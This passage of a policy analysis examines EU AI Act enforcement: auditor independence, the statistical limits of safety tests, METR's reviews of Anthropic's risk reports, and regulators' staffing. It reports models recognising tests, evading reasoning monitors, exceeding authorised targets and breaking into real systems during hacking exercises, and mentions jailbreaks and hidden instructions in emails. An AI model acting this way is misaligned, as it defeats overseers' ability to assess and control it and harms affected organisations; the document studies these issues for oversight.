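The best evidence on the problem comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers made several changes:

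- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they had independent staff repeat some of the measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and plants reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

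The experiment shows that auditors can report much more honestly under different incentives. It does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid them, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much.

The comparison with notified bodies also has limits. A notified body can lose its designation, and with it a large part of its business, whereas auditors in Gujarat seem to have had little to fear from filing a false report. But bias would be harder to prove in a notified body's judgement. Anyone with the right equipment can check a pollution reading by measuring again, while two honest assessors could disagree about whether Kestrin had tested enough portable images.

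A European case shows a different weakness, which is that a manufacturer can hide fraud from its assessor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system and visited it repeatedly without discovering the substitution. French inspectors uncovered it in 2010, after about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

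In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that medical device law at the time placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Newer law requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

PIP deliberately deceived its assessor, so the case does not prove that payment made TÜV Rheinland lenient. A government inspector who looked at the same documents could have missed the fraud too. An assessor of AI must therefore examine the product that customers receive. If Kestrin ran its software on its own servers, it could send the assessor's images to a better model than the one hospitals used. The assessor could guard against this by testing the software through an ordinary hospital account.

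Annex VII requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones. Kestrin would still face unannounced audits under medical device law, but the provider of an emotion recognition system might not.

To guard against conflicts of interest, Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors cannot help design or market high-risk AI systems, and it cannot do consultancy work that might compromise its judgement. It must also have enough competent staff of its own to check any work it gives to others.

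Other articles make it harder for providers to shop around for a lenient assessor. A provider must declare that it has not applied to two notified bodies at once, and a notified body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. National authorities monitor the bodies they have designated, and the Commission can suspend or withdraw a designation if a country fails to act.

These rules exclude many obvious conflicts, but the company still generally chooses and pays its assessor. The exception is Article 75(1e), under which the Commission appears to choose the notified body, though the provider still pays. Repeat tests may be the easiest part of the Gujarat reforms to copy, because market surveillance authorities already have the power to test products on sale. However, the Act sets no minimum number of certified systems they must retest.

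## How much can model tests prove about safety?

Tests can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Passing a test only puts an upper limit on how often the model fails under test conditions, and in 2026 the most capable models often detected that they were being tested. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk, it agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence much too weak to establish it.

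### Three claims about safety

A company that calls its model safe may mean that the model cannot do something dangerous, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would not do so even if it could. Each claim needs different tests.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Difficult tasks, with good tools and no refusals | Whether a more skilled tester would have got more out of the model |
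| The safeguards would stop it | Deliberate attacks on filters, refusal training and monitoring | Whether an attack that nobody tried would work |
| The model would not choose to do it | Situations in which it could misbehave, and searches of its past behaviour | Whether it behaves the same way outside tests |

Halden, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, made two of these claims about biological weapons. Its model barely helped trained biologists, which suggests that it cannot do much for them. The model helped novices considerably until Halden added safeguards, so its claim about novices depended on them. Neither result shows what the model would do on its own initiative, for example while working unattended on Halden's software.

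The first claim is the most reassuring when it is true. A model that cannot break into a hospital's network is no threat to that network, whatever its filters or tendencies. But as models improve, the claim fails for more tasks, and the developer then has to rely on the other two claims. OpenAI has already reached that point with hacking, since it gives GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capability.

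### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose Halden sends its model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on p at the value where this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

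The 95% upper bound for 300 clean trials is therefore 1%. A higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure, but any lower rate remains plausible. Halden would need about 300,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000. If each trial were an hour-long agent task, they would take 34 years to run one after another. Halden could run thousands of tasks in parallel, but it would still have to write enough different ones. It could not run that many tests with human novices.

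Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many chances the model has to fail. If people sent Halden's model 50,000 such requests a year, a 1% failure rate would let 500 through. One attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same calculation applies to OpenAI's published result for Astra. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement for any reasonable number of trials, but 50 trials without a failure would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, and 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. In a later update to the system card, OpenAI warned that the absence of observed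 failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Why real use breaks the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the conditions of real use, but attackers study each refusal, change their approach and share whatever works. Halden's filter might stop all but one in 10,000 harmful requests on Monday and fail against almost everyone on Tuesday, after somebody publishes a jailbreak. The time, skill and money that experts need to defeat a safeguard are therefore often more informative than its success rate on a fixed list of requests.

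Ordinary use of a model also changes after testing. Halden might test a chatbot in January and connect it to customers' email in March, so the January trials would not have included emails with hidden instructions.

Trials can also be too similar to count separately. If Halden wrote its 300 requests by rewording ten basic ones 30 times each, and the model treated every version of a request alike, Halden would effectively have only ten trials, and the upper bound would be about 26%.

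Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently 18 models solve simple problems. The Google researchers collected 136 problems, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and wrote three close variants of each. They asked each model all 544 questions six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got all four versions of a problem right on four tries each for only 86% of problems on average. The weakest of the 18 could solve almost every problem at least once but solved less than a fifth of them reliably.

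If errors had been spread evenly, a model with 97% accuracy would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The actual figure was 86%, because errors cluster on particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A safety test that left out a cluster of questions like this could find no failures, however many trials it included.

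The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual people also got about 9% of the original problems wrong. The benchmark contains no dangerous tasks, and its main lesson for safety testing is that the usual average over single tries hides the best and worst results. Someone who wants to misuse a model may need it to succeed only once, so a test of a dangerous ability should look at the model's best result over many tries. A safeguard has to work every time, so its worst result matters more.

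### Weak elicitation

A tester who prompts a model poorly may wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability. The code of practice therefore requires good elicitation of a model's abilities, but companies have often said little about how they do this. In its November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute found descriptions of elicitation methods for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. OpenAI said it used versions without refusal training where relevant, but did not say in which tests.

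The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. OpenAI reported results over 12 attempts for some hacking exercises, and Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50. A model that solves an exercise 10% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 99% chance in 50.

Even with good elicitation, tests cannot show the limit of a model's abilities if the tasks are too easy. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on past trends, a little extra information from Anthropic, and having seen the model misread nuanced instructions and focus on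 poor measures of success. This expert judgement may well be right, but another expert could disagree without contradicting any test result.

Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own tests. *Risk Report: August 2026*, which covers the risks from the company's models between February and July, still rates the risk from automated research as low. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, says the company is less sure than before, because its best task-based tests are now so easy that they no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

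### Models that recognise tests

The hardest claim to test is that a model would not choose to cause harm, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research found signs of such recognition in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, lists more such signs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

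Suppose a model recognises 41% of 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 177 trials are then informative about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound rises modestly, from 1% to 1.7%. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so the true share could be much higher. If it were close to 100%, running more trials of the same kind would not help.

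In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work or cause other serious harm by acting on its own. METR's main disagreement was that the model might have recognised when it was being tested, weakening Anthropic's assessment of its behaviour (METR, 2026).

A model that recognizes a test could also look worse than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes its target is imaginary has less reason to be careful. Ideally, testers would use situations that a model cannot distinguish from real work, but more realistic tests can let a model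 do more damage if it fails.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

A model's written reasoning is often the best evidence of why it behaved well. It can show whether the model decided against a harmful action, didn't think of it, or suspected it was being tested. This evidence became less reliable in 2026. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged monitors were substantially less able to follow Astra's reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

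OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, and according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitors in some tests. Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the model can do so, not that it tends to. The company saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. But OpenAI measured that improvement partly with the same kind of evidence that had become harder to trust.

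Training can contribute to the problem. If a developer grades a model on its written reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever earns a good grade. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists grading pressure on the model's reasoning among the problems in Anthropic's August document. An outside tester would have to see the training records to discover this pressure, because questioning the finished model would not reveal it. The AI Office's first questions about monitoring concerned how companies watch their models in public use, but the office could also ask whether reasoning was graded during training.

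### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of 20 October 2026 is the closest existing example of an outside group verifying a frontier developer's whole case for safety. Anthropic had argued in its August report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Six months earlier, it had called the same risk "very low".

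For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no new tests. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions after showing Anthropic the text.

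METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, based mainly on the limits of what the models could do and much less on the company's safeguards or training methods. Of the three claims, METR accepted the first but was not convinced that the second and third could support the conclusion. Relying on the models' limits makes the agreement fragile, because the next model will be more capable, and METR already could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities on software tasks.

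Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This second criticism is more serious, because methods that would miss a higher risk can't show that the risk is low.

The internal version also contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the safeguards too much and had no way to notice.

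METR reviewed four of Anthropic's risk arguments in 2026. It lists what it received for the first review (METR, 2026) and published the second in May (METR, 2026). The last is its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages withheld from the public, a draft internal review and answers to over two dozen questions | Test recognition may have weakened the assessment |
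| May | Automated research, as of February | Additional non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October | Misalignment, as of July | The internal report only | Risk probably low, but the evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November | Automated research, as of July | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

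Access improved before the last of these. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and that it had no veto over the risk analysis they published, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But Anthropic could still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

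Even with deeper access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's willingness to publish harsh findings is some evidence of its independence, but the veto Anthropic held over the October review weakens that evidence.

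### What could a regulator have concluded?

Given the same internal report, the AI Office could not have shown that Anthropic's models were either safe or dangerous. It could still have reached a useful legal conclusion, because the AI Act requires providers to assess their risks properly as well as keep them low. The Office could have agreed that the risk was probably low but found that the company had not justified that estimate.

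Unlike METR, the AI Office could then formally request every example of failed monitoring, test the model itself if the reply was insufficient, and ask other developers the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily, assessed the risk of agents operating without permission inside AI companies. If the AI Office ran the same kind of assessment, no company could decline to include models covered by the Act.

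METR can publish a best guess, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which has to defend its decisions in court. A finding that "we are not confident that your methods would detect a higher risk" would be a good reason to demand more evidence, but the Commission would still need its own evaluation before it could order new safeguards. Some of the evidence might also concern unreleased models, which Anthropic's report covers but the Act may not.

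### Tests still find real faults

Testing is much better at finding problems than at proving their absence. If a model breaks into a system in one test, that shows it is capable of doing so, however many later tests pass without a break-in.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the British AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The sample is small, but it puts the true rate in that set-up between about 11% and 35%. An evaluator would have needed far more than 43 runs to show that the behaviour was rare.

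Preparing evidence for an outsider can also uncover faults. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth in some that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first, although it still depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

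Operational records can reveal problems that tests miss. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content. The gap made the company less confident about the risk of known chemical and biological weapons. Attacking a filter shows how well it works where it is running, but a regulator would need operational records to know that it was running everywhere.

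### How a structured safety argument works

Since no single test can establish safety, developers have begun to combine different kinds of evidence in a structured argument. They state a main conclusion, divide it into smaller claims that would together support it, and attach evidence and assumptions to each. Reviewers can then challenge one claim at a time. An early example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which appeared with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

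The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. An outsider could check some of them much more easily than others.

| Claim, in simplified form | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities | Repeat and extend the ability tests, with access to the models |
| Known misalignment would cause little harm | Search the company's records of incidents independently |
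| Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely | Repeat the behavioural tests, and judge the training process from internal documents |
| Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitors catch |
| The analysis covers the important threats | Look for missing threats, even without access |

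The remaining claims concern misalignment that appears only in certain situations, misalignment that someone creates deliberately, and whether safeguards would also work against a model that was misaligned throughout. Anthropic says the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work in that last case. It also lists reasons why the argument could fail, including hidden abilities stronger than it believes, sudden changes as models grow, and models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic has detected. The report includes a review by Claude, which may identify gaps in the reasoning but provides little evidence that Claude itself is safe.

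An example with invented numbers shows how the claims depend on each other. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault and a 20% chance that monitoring would miss it, so the risk of an undetected fault is 1%. If a reviewer sees withheld examples and decides that monitoring would miss the fault half the time, the risk rises to 2.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

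Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes the two failures are unrelated. A model that is good at hiding its goals from testers may also be good at hiding its actions from monitors. An outsider should therefore check whether one fact could undermine several parts of the argument at once. An obvious candidate is that the model can tell when it is being tested.

A structured argument can also make weak evidence look more rigorous than it is. A reader checking eight claims and their numbered sub-claims may forget to ask whether the list is complete. But a regulator who receives only test scores has to guess how the company got from them to a decision. If Anthropic had published only the scores, METR could not have identified so precisely which parts of the argument failed to support the conclusion.

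### Disclosing the choices behind a test

Some steps in a safety argument are decisions that more testing cannot settle. Martino Lena gives the example of how OpenAI scored refusals in Astra's ability tests. A model that refuses to help could have been able to do so or not. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating a dangerous ability but makes the company less likely to miss one. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. It scores 70% under OpenAI's rule and 50% if refusals count as failures, so a risk tier that began at 60% would apply only under OpenAI's rule.

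OpenAI also released Astra after finding its reasoning harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. OpenAI was therefore relying less on the second safety claim and more on the third, which tests support least. Martino Lena also cites Anthropic, which did not give the British institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release and, a few days later, promised to admit embedded outside evaluators.

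All these decisions may be defensible. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would put them on record. The next revision of the code of practice would list the points in a model's life where such judgements arise, from identifying risks to monitoring after release, and the AI Office would maintain the list. Each provider would record what it decided at each point and on what principle. The AI Office could then see which companies were consistent outliers and ask them why.

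The proposal would not show the AI Office which choice was right, and companies could fill in the list with stock phrases. The list would also omit any judgement the Office had not thought to include. But the proposal would cost much less than a new evaluation and could begin with documents that companies already publish. If OpenAI counted refusals as successes and a rival counted them as failures, the AI Office would know not to compare their scores directly.

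## Do the authorities and assessors have enough staff and expertise?

The AI Office probably has enough specialists to read what frontier developers send it, but too few to test several of their models in depth at once. National authorities and notified bodies have started late. Estimates of how short of staff they will be are still mostly predictions, some of them from organisations with a financial interest.

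### How many people at the AI Office work on safety?

The best figure comes from the Commission, whose AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers began in August 2026. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, reports that Henna Virkkunen gave these numbers to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. After news of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities, Müller had asked how many officials worked on advanced models.

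Whether the unit has enough staff depends partly on its workload. The chairs who drafted the code of practice expected 5 to 15 companies to follow its safety chapter. If ten companies each released two models a year, the unit would receive 20 Model Reports, each covering at least four risks. Its 40 staff could carefully read the resulting risk assessments, which would number at least 80 a year, or two per person, plus updates.

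Checking the reports independently would take far more people. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from the non-profit METR nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. If the AI Office put six people on each developer, 40 staff could cover six companies, leaving four to read reports, answer complaints and prepare legal cases. METR's reviews of Anthropic focused on misalignment and automated research. A full check would also need biologists and specialists in manipulation.

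The unit's strength in cybersecurity is relevant to the incidents of summer 2026, when models broke out of their test environments, but less useful for judging whether a company chose the right laboratory tasks for a biological weapons test. Some expertise is available elsewhere in the EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos.

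### A duty to provide resources, without a number

The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office more to do. It now supervises many AI systems as well as models and may open its own sandbox. According to Uuk, the office is also working on innovation policy, the EU KIDS Act and an action plan on cybersecurity and AI.

Amended Article 64 requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources. According to the preamble of the European Union's amending regulation, these should be human, financial and technical, and should include enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise". They should allow the office to do its enforcement work within reasonable timeframes.

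The emphasis on permanent staff is sensible because the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and a court case can follow. If the only engineer who understood a test left after two years, the Commission might struggle to defend the result against a company that still employed the people who built the model.

But the preamble gives no number of staff and makes the duty subject to the EU's normal budget procedure and its next long-term budget. The Commission could therefore argue that 40 specialists were adequate, or that 80 were necessary but unaffordable. Members of the European Parliament can use the duty to press for more money, but a company or campaign group would struggle to enforce it in court.

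Britain's AI Security Institute, which found serious faults in tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5, also uses outside help. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a notice on the British government's procurement site, Find Tender, records a contract for research and evaluations in those two areas. An authority that buys in expertise may therefore still have its own. The institute also paid about £64,000 for an outside review of how it assesses risk, according to another Find Tender notice, *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*. The AI Office could commission a similar review at little cost, and a company would find it harder to attack a test method that an outsider had already examined.

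### What €9 million of outside help buys

The AI Office's main purchase of outside expertise is a tender worth €9,080,000, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six contracts each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth pays for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents.

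The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, requires the contractors on the five risks to hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of ability should cause concern. They must fit existing public tests into that analysis and build new tests that only the Commission can see. They must also write a standard procedure for assessing risks, brief the office on new developments and run complex evaluations on request, such as attacks on a model's safeguards or studies of how much it helps people do something dangerous.

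The private tests may be the most valuable part, because a company can train its model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the model can then score well without being any safer. The analysis of thresholds could also help with a weakness in the code of practice, which lets every company set its own limits. If the AI Office had its own view of when a model gives novices too much help, it could tell Halden, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, why 35 percentage points was too high.

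In February 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, announced that it would lead the three-year CBRN contract. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as its partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI will also be a subcontractor on the harmful manipulation contract, for which it will attack models' safeguards.

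The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs until the end of 2028. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post that encouraged safety organisations to bid, listed modest budgets of €1.8 million for CBRN risks, €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million for loss of control. Spread over three years and divided equally among the six organisations, the CBRN money would come to €100,000 each a year, perhaps enough for one experienced specialist. The contract can pay for good test design and some evaluations, but the AI Office could not use it to repeat every biological test that ten companies report.

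### The same few experts work for everyone

SecureBio (2026) calls the EU contract its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI, the American counterpart of the British institute. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released them. The same non-profit therefore helps a leading developer, the United States and the EU judge biological risks.

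This has advantages, because SecureBio has tested the latest models and knows how much effort it takes to bring out their abilities. An organisation that had never worked with a developer would have to learn this at the AI Office's expense.

The Commission would have to consider a possible conflict of interest before it appointed SecureBio to evaluate an OpenAI model. Even if SecureBio were completely impartial, its tests might overlook one way in which a model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's outside evaluation, the American government's tests and the EU's tests might then all miss it, and their agreement would wrongly look like independent confirmation. The AI Office could reduce this risk by having its own staff or a different contractor design some of the tests.

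Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice and now develops evaluations to help enforce the AI Act. Its earlier work gives it useful knowledge of the code, but it may be slow to notice weaknesses in an approach it helped develop.

### Sixty part-time advisers

The Scientific Panel adds more to the range of expertise than to staff time. The European Commission's (2025) call for applicants set the number of experts at 60 and said they would be appointed in a personal capacity, so an expert from a university does not bring its laboratory or research team. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the two-year appointments on 1 June 2026. The members have experience in fields such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

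If every member gave two days a month, the panel would supply 1,440 days of work a year, about as much as six or seven full-time staff. It would have to divide that time between classifying models, advising on evaluation methods, looking for systemic risks and helping national authorities with cross-border cases. That is enough time to review a test plan or suggest questions for OpenAI, as the panel did in autumn 2026, but not enough to replace a permanent testing team.

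The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This rules out many of the people who know frontier models best, because they work for the companies that make them. The rule is also hard to apply to panel members from outside evaluators, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, because developers give these organisations access and sometimes pay them. The Commission can partly address this by keeping members off cases that involve companies they have worked with. The panel has 60 members, so the Commission should usually be able to ask someone else, though perhaps not on a narrow subject such as deception in AI agents.

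Member states can also call on the panel but may have to pay for it. The July 2026 amendments simplified the fees, so a national authority pays an expert the same as the Commission would. This helps a small country that needs a specialist for two weeks but can't justify a permanent hire.

### Are national authorities ready?

Missed deadlines are the clearest evidence of a national shortfall. In November 2025 the European Commission listed delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies among the problems that could jeopardise the Act. However, missed deadlines do not prove that a country lacks engineers, because they can have other causes, such as slow legislation or disputes between ministries.

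Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, made the most detailed study of preparations for sandboxes. She analysed the AI Act and policy documents, and drew on research on sandboxes in finance. She sorted the member states into four groups, using information that authorities and lawyers had made public by June 2025.

| Stage in June 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Sandbox running | Spain |
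| Actively preparing | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Clear intentions | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plans | With a financial sandbox in 2024: Austria, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia, Sweden. Without one: Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Romania, Slovenia |

The list omits Greece, and by December 2026 it was almost a year and a half old. The method measures what governments had announced, which may differ from what they had prepared. For example, France and Denmark are in the last group, although Ahern notes that their data protection authorities have valuable experience running sandboxes that involve AI. The study is good evidence that most countries were not close to opening a sandbox in mid-2025, but weak evidence about how many will miss the new August 2027 deadline.

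Ahern suggests that experience with financial sandboxes may have helped the early movers, but her lists support this only modestly. Eight of the ten countries in the first three groups had a financial sandbox in 2024, compared with ten of the 16 in the last group. With so few countries, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Ahern's three challenges

The first challenge Ahern identifies is capacity, because supervising a project takes a lot of staff time and the staff need to understand the technology, the AI Act and fundamental rights. To supervise Corvel, the imaginary French firm with a recruitment tool, the authority would need someone who could judge the firm's test for hidden instructions in CVs and someone who knew discrimination law. If the authority had only lawyers, it might approve a test that a competent attacker could easily defeat.

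Coordination is difficult both within and between countries. A sandbox authority must work with the bodies responsible for areas such as data protection, equality and consumer protection, each of which can still enforce its own law. Authorities in different countries may also give companies different answers to the same question. The Commission's detailed rules, which should reduce this problem, arrived only in November 2026, less than nine months before the deadline. Marcelin had warned in March that, without them, countries were having to design sandboxes and train staff on their own.

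The third challenge is to make sandboxes attractive to providers. Companies may not want to disclose trade secrets to an authority that also deals with their competitors, or to show a regulator how far they are from complying. Ahern also cites anecdotal evidence from advisers that larger companies with good lawyers and testing teams may skip sandboxes, since they can go straight to conformity assessment. Frontier developers fall into that group.

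An authority without technical staff gives poor advice, so fewer companies apply, and the authority then learns less and finds it harder to justify hiring. Spain has so far avoided this. The first call for its sandbox pilot attracted 44 applications for 12 places. This is encouraging evidence of demand, but it comes from one pilot, and companies may be less eager when 27 countries offer similar sandboxes.

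A shortage of staff or expertise would matter more in market surveillance than in sandboxes, because Corvel can skip the sandbox and assess its own product. A market surveillance authority may then be the only outside body that ever checks it. Article 70 of the Act requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' staff and money, and on whether these are adequate. If the Commission published those reports in a common format, outsiders could compare how many people in each country can test an AI system, instead of guessing from missed deadlines.

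### Why notified bodies expect a bottleneck

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, has warned repeatedly about capacity. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that it told the Commission in October 2025 that a shortage of notified bodies would jeopardise enforcement and delay new products. The AI Act requires notified bodies to employ specialists, and Team-NB feared that overly detailed rules on qualifications would raise costs by forcing them to hire too many. Unclear rules could also add to the work, because companies would send incomplete applications that assessors would have to review several times.

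Team-NB repeated the warning after legislators agreed to delay the requirements for medical devices until August 2028. It argued that countries had made little use of almost two years, and that they could not start designating notified bodies until the EU and national governments adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and for them to assess every device that needed a certificate. Late harmonised standards would complicate each assessment. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and, under current policies, a "failed implementation" of the Act for medical devices.

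Team-NB has an interest in this prediction, because its members would bear the cost of a demanding designation procedure and the association has asked for compensation. But the prediction has a precedent in the EU's 2017 medical device law, which required notified bodies to obtain a new designation. Too few had done so when the law took effect in 2021. In 2023 legislators extended the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly because notified bodies lacked capacity and partly because manufacturers had been slow to prepare.

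The July 2026 amendments are meant to prevent a repeat. An organisation seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment, if the product law provides for this. An organisation already designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. Existing notified bodies for regulated products can also assess AI under certain conditions for 18 months while they seek their new designation.

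| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Existing notified bodies can begin assessing high-risk AI in their products |
| Early 2027 | Earliest date when Team-NB expects designation under the AI Act to begin |
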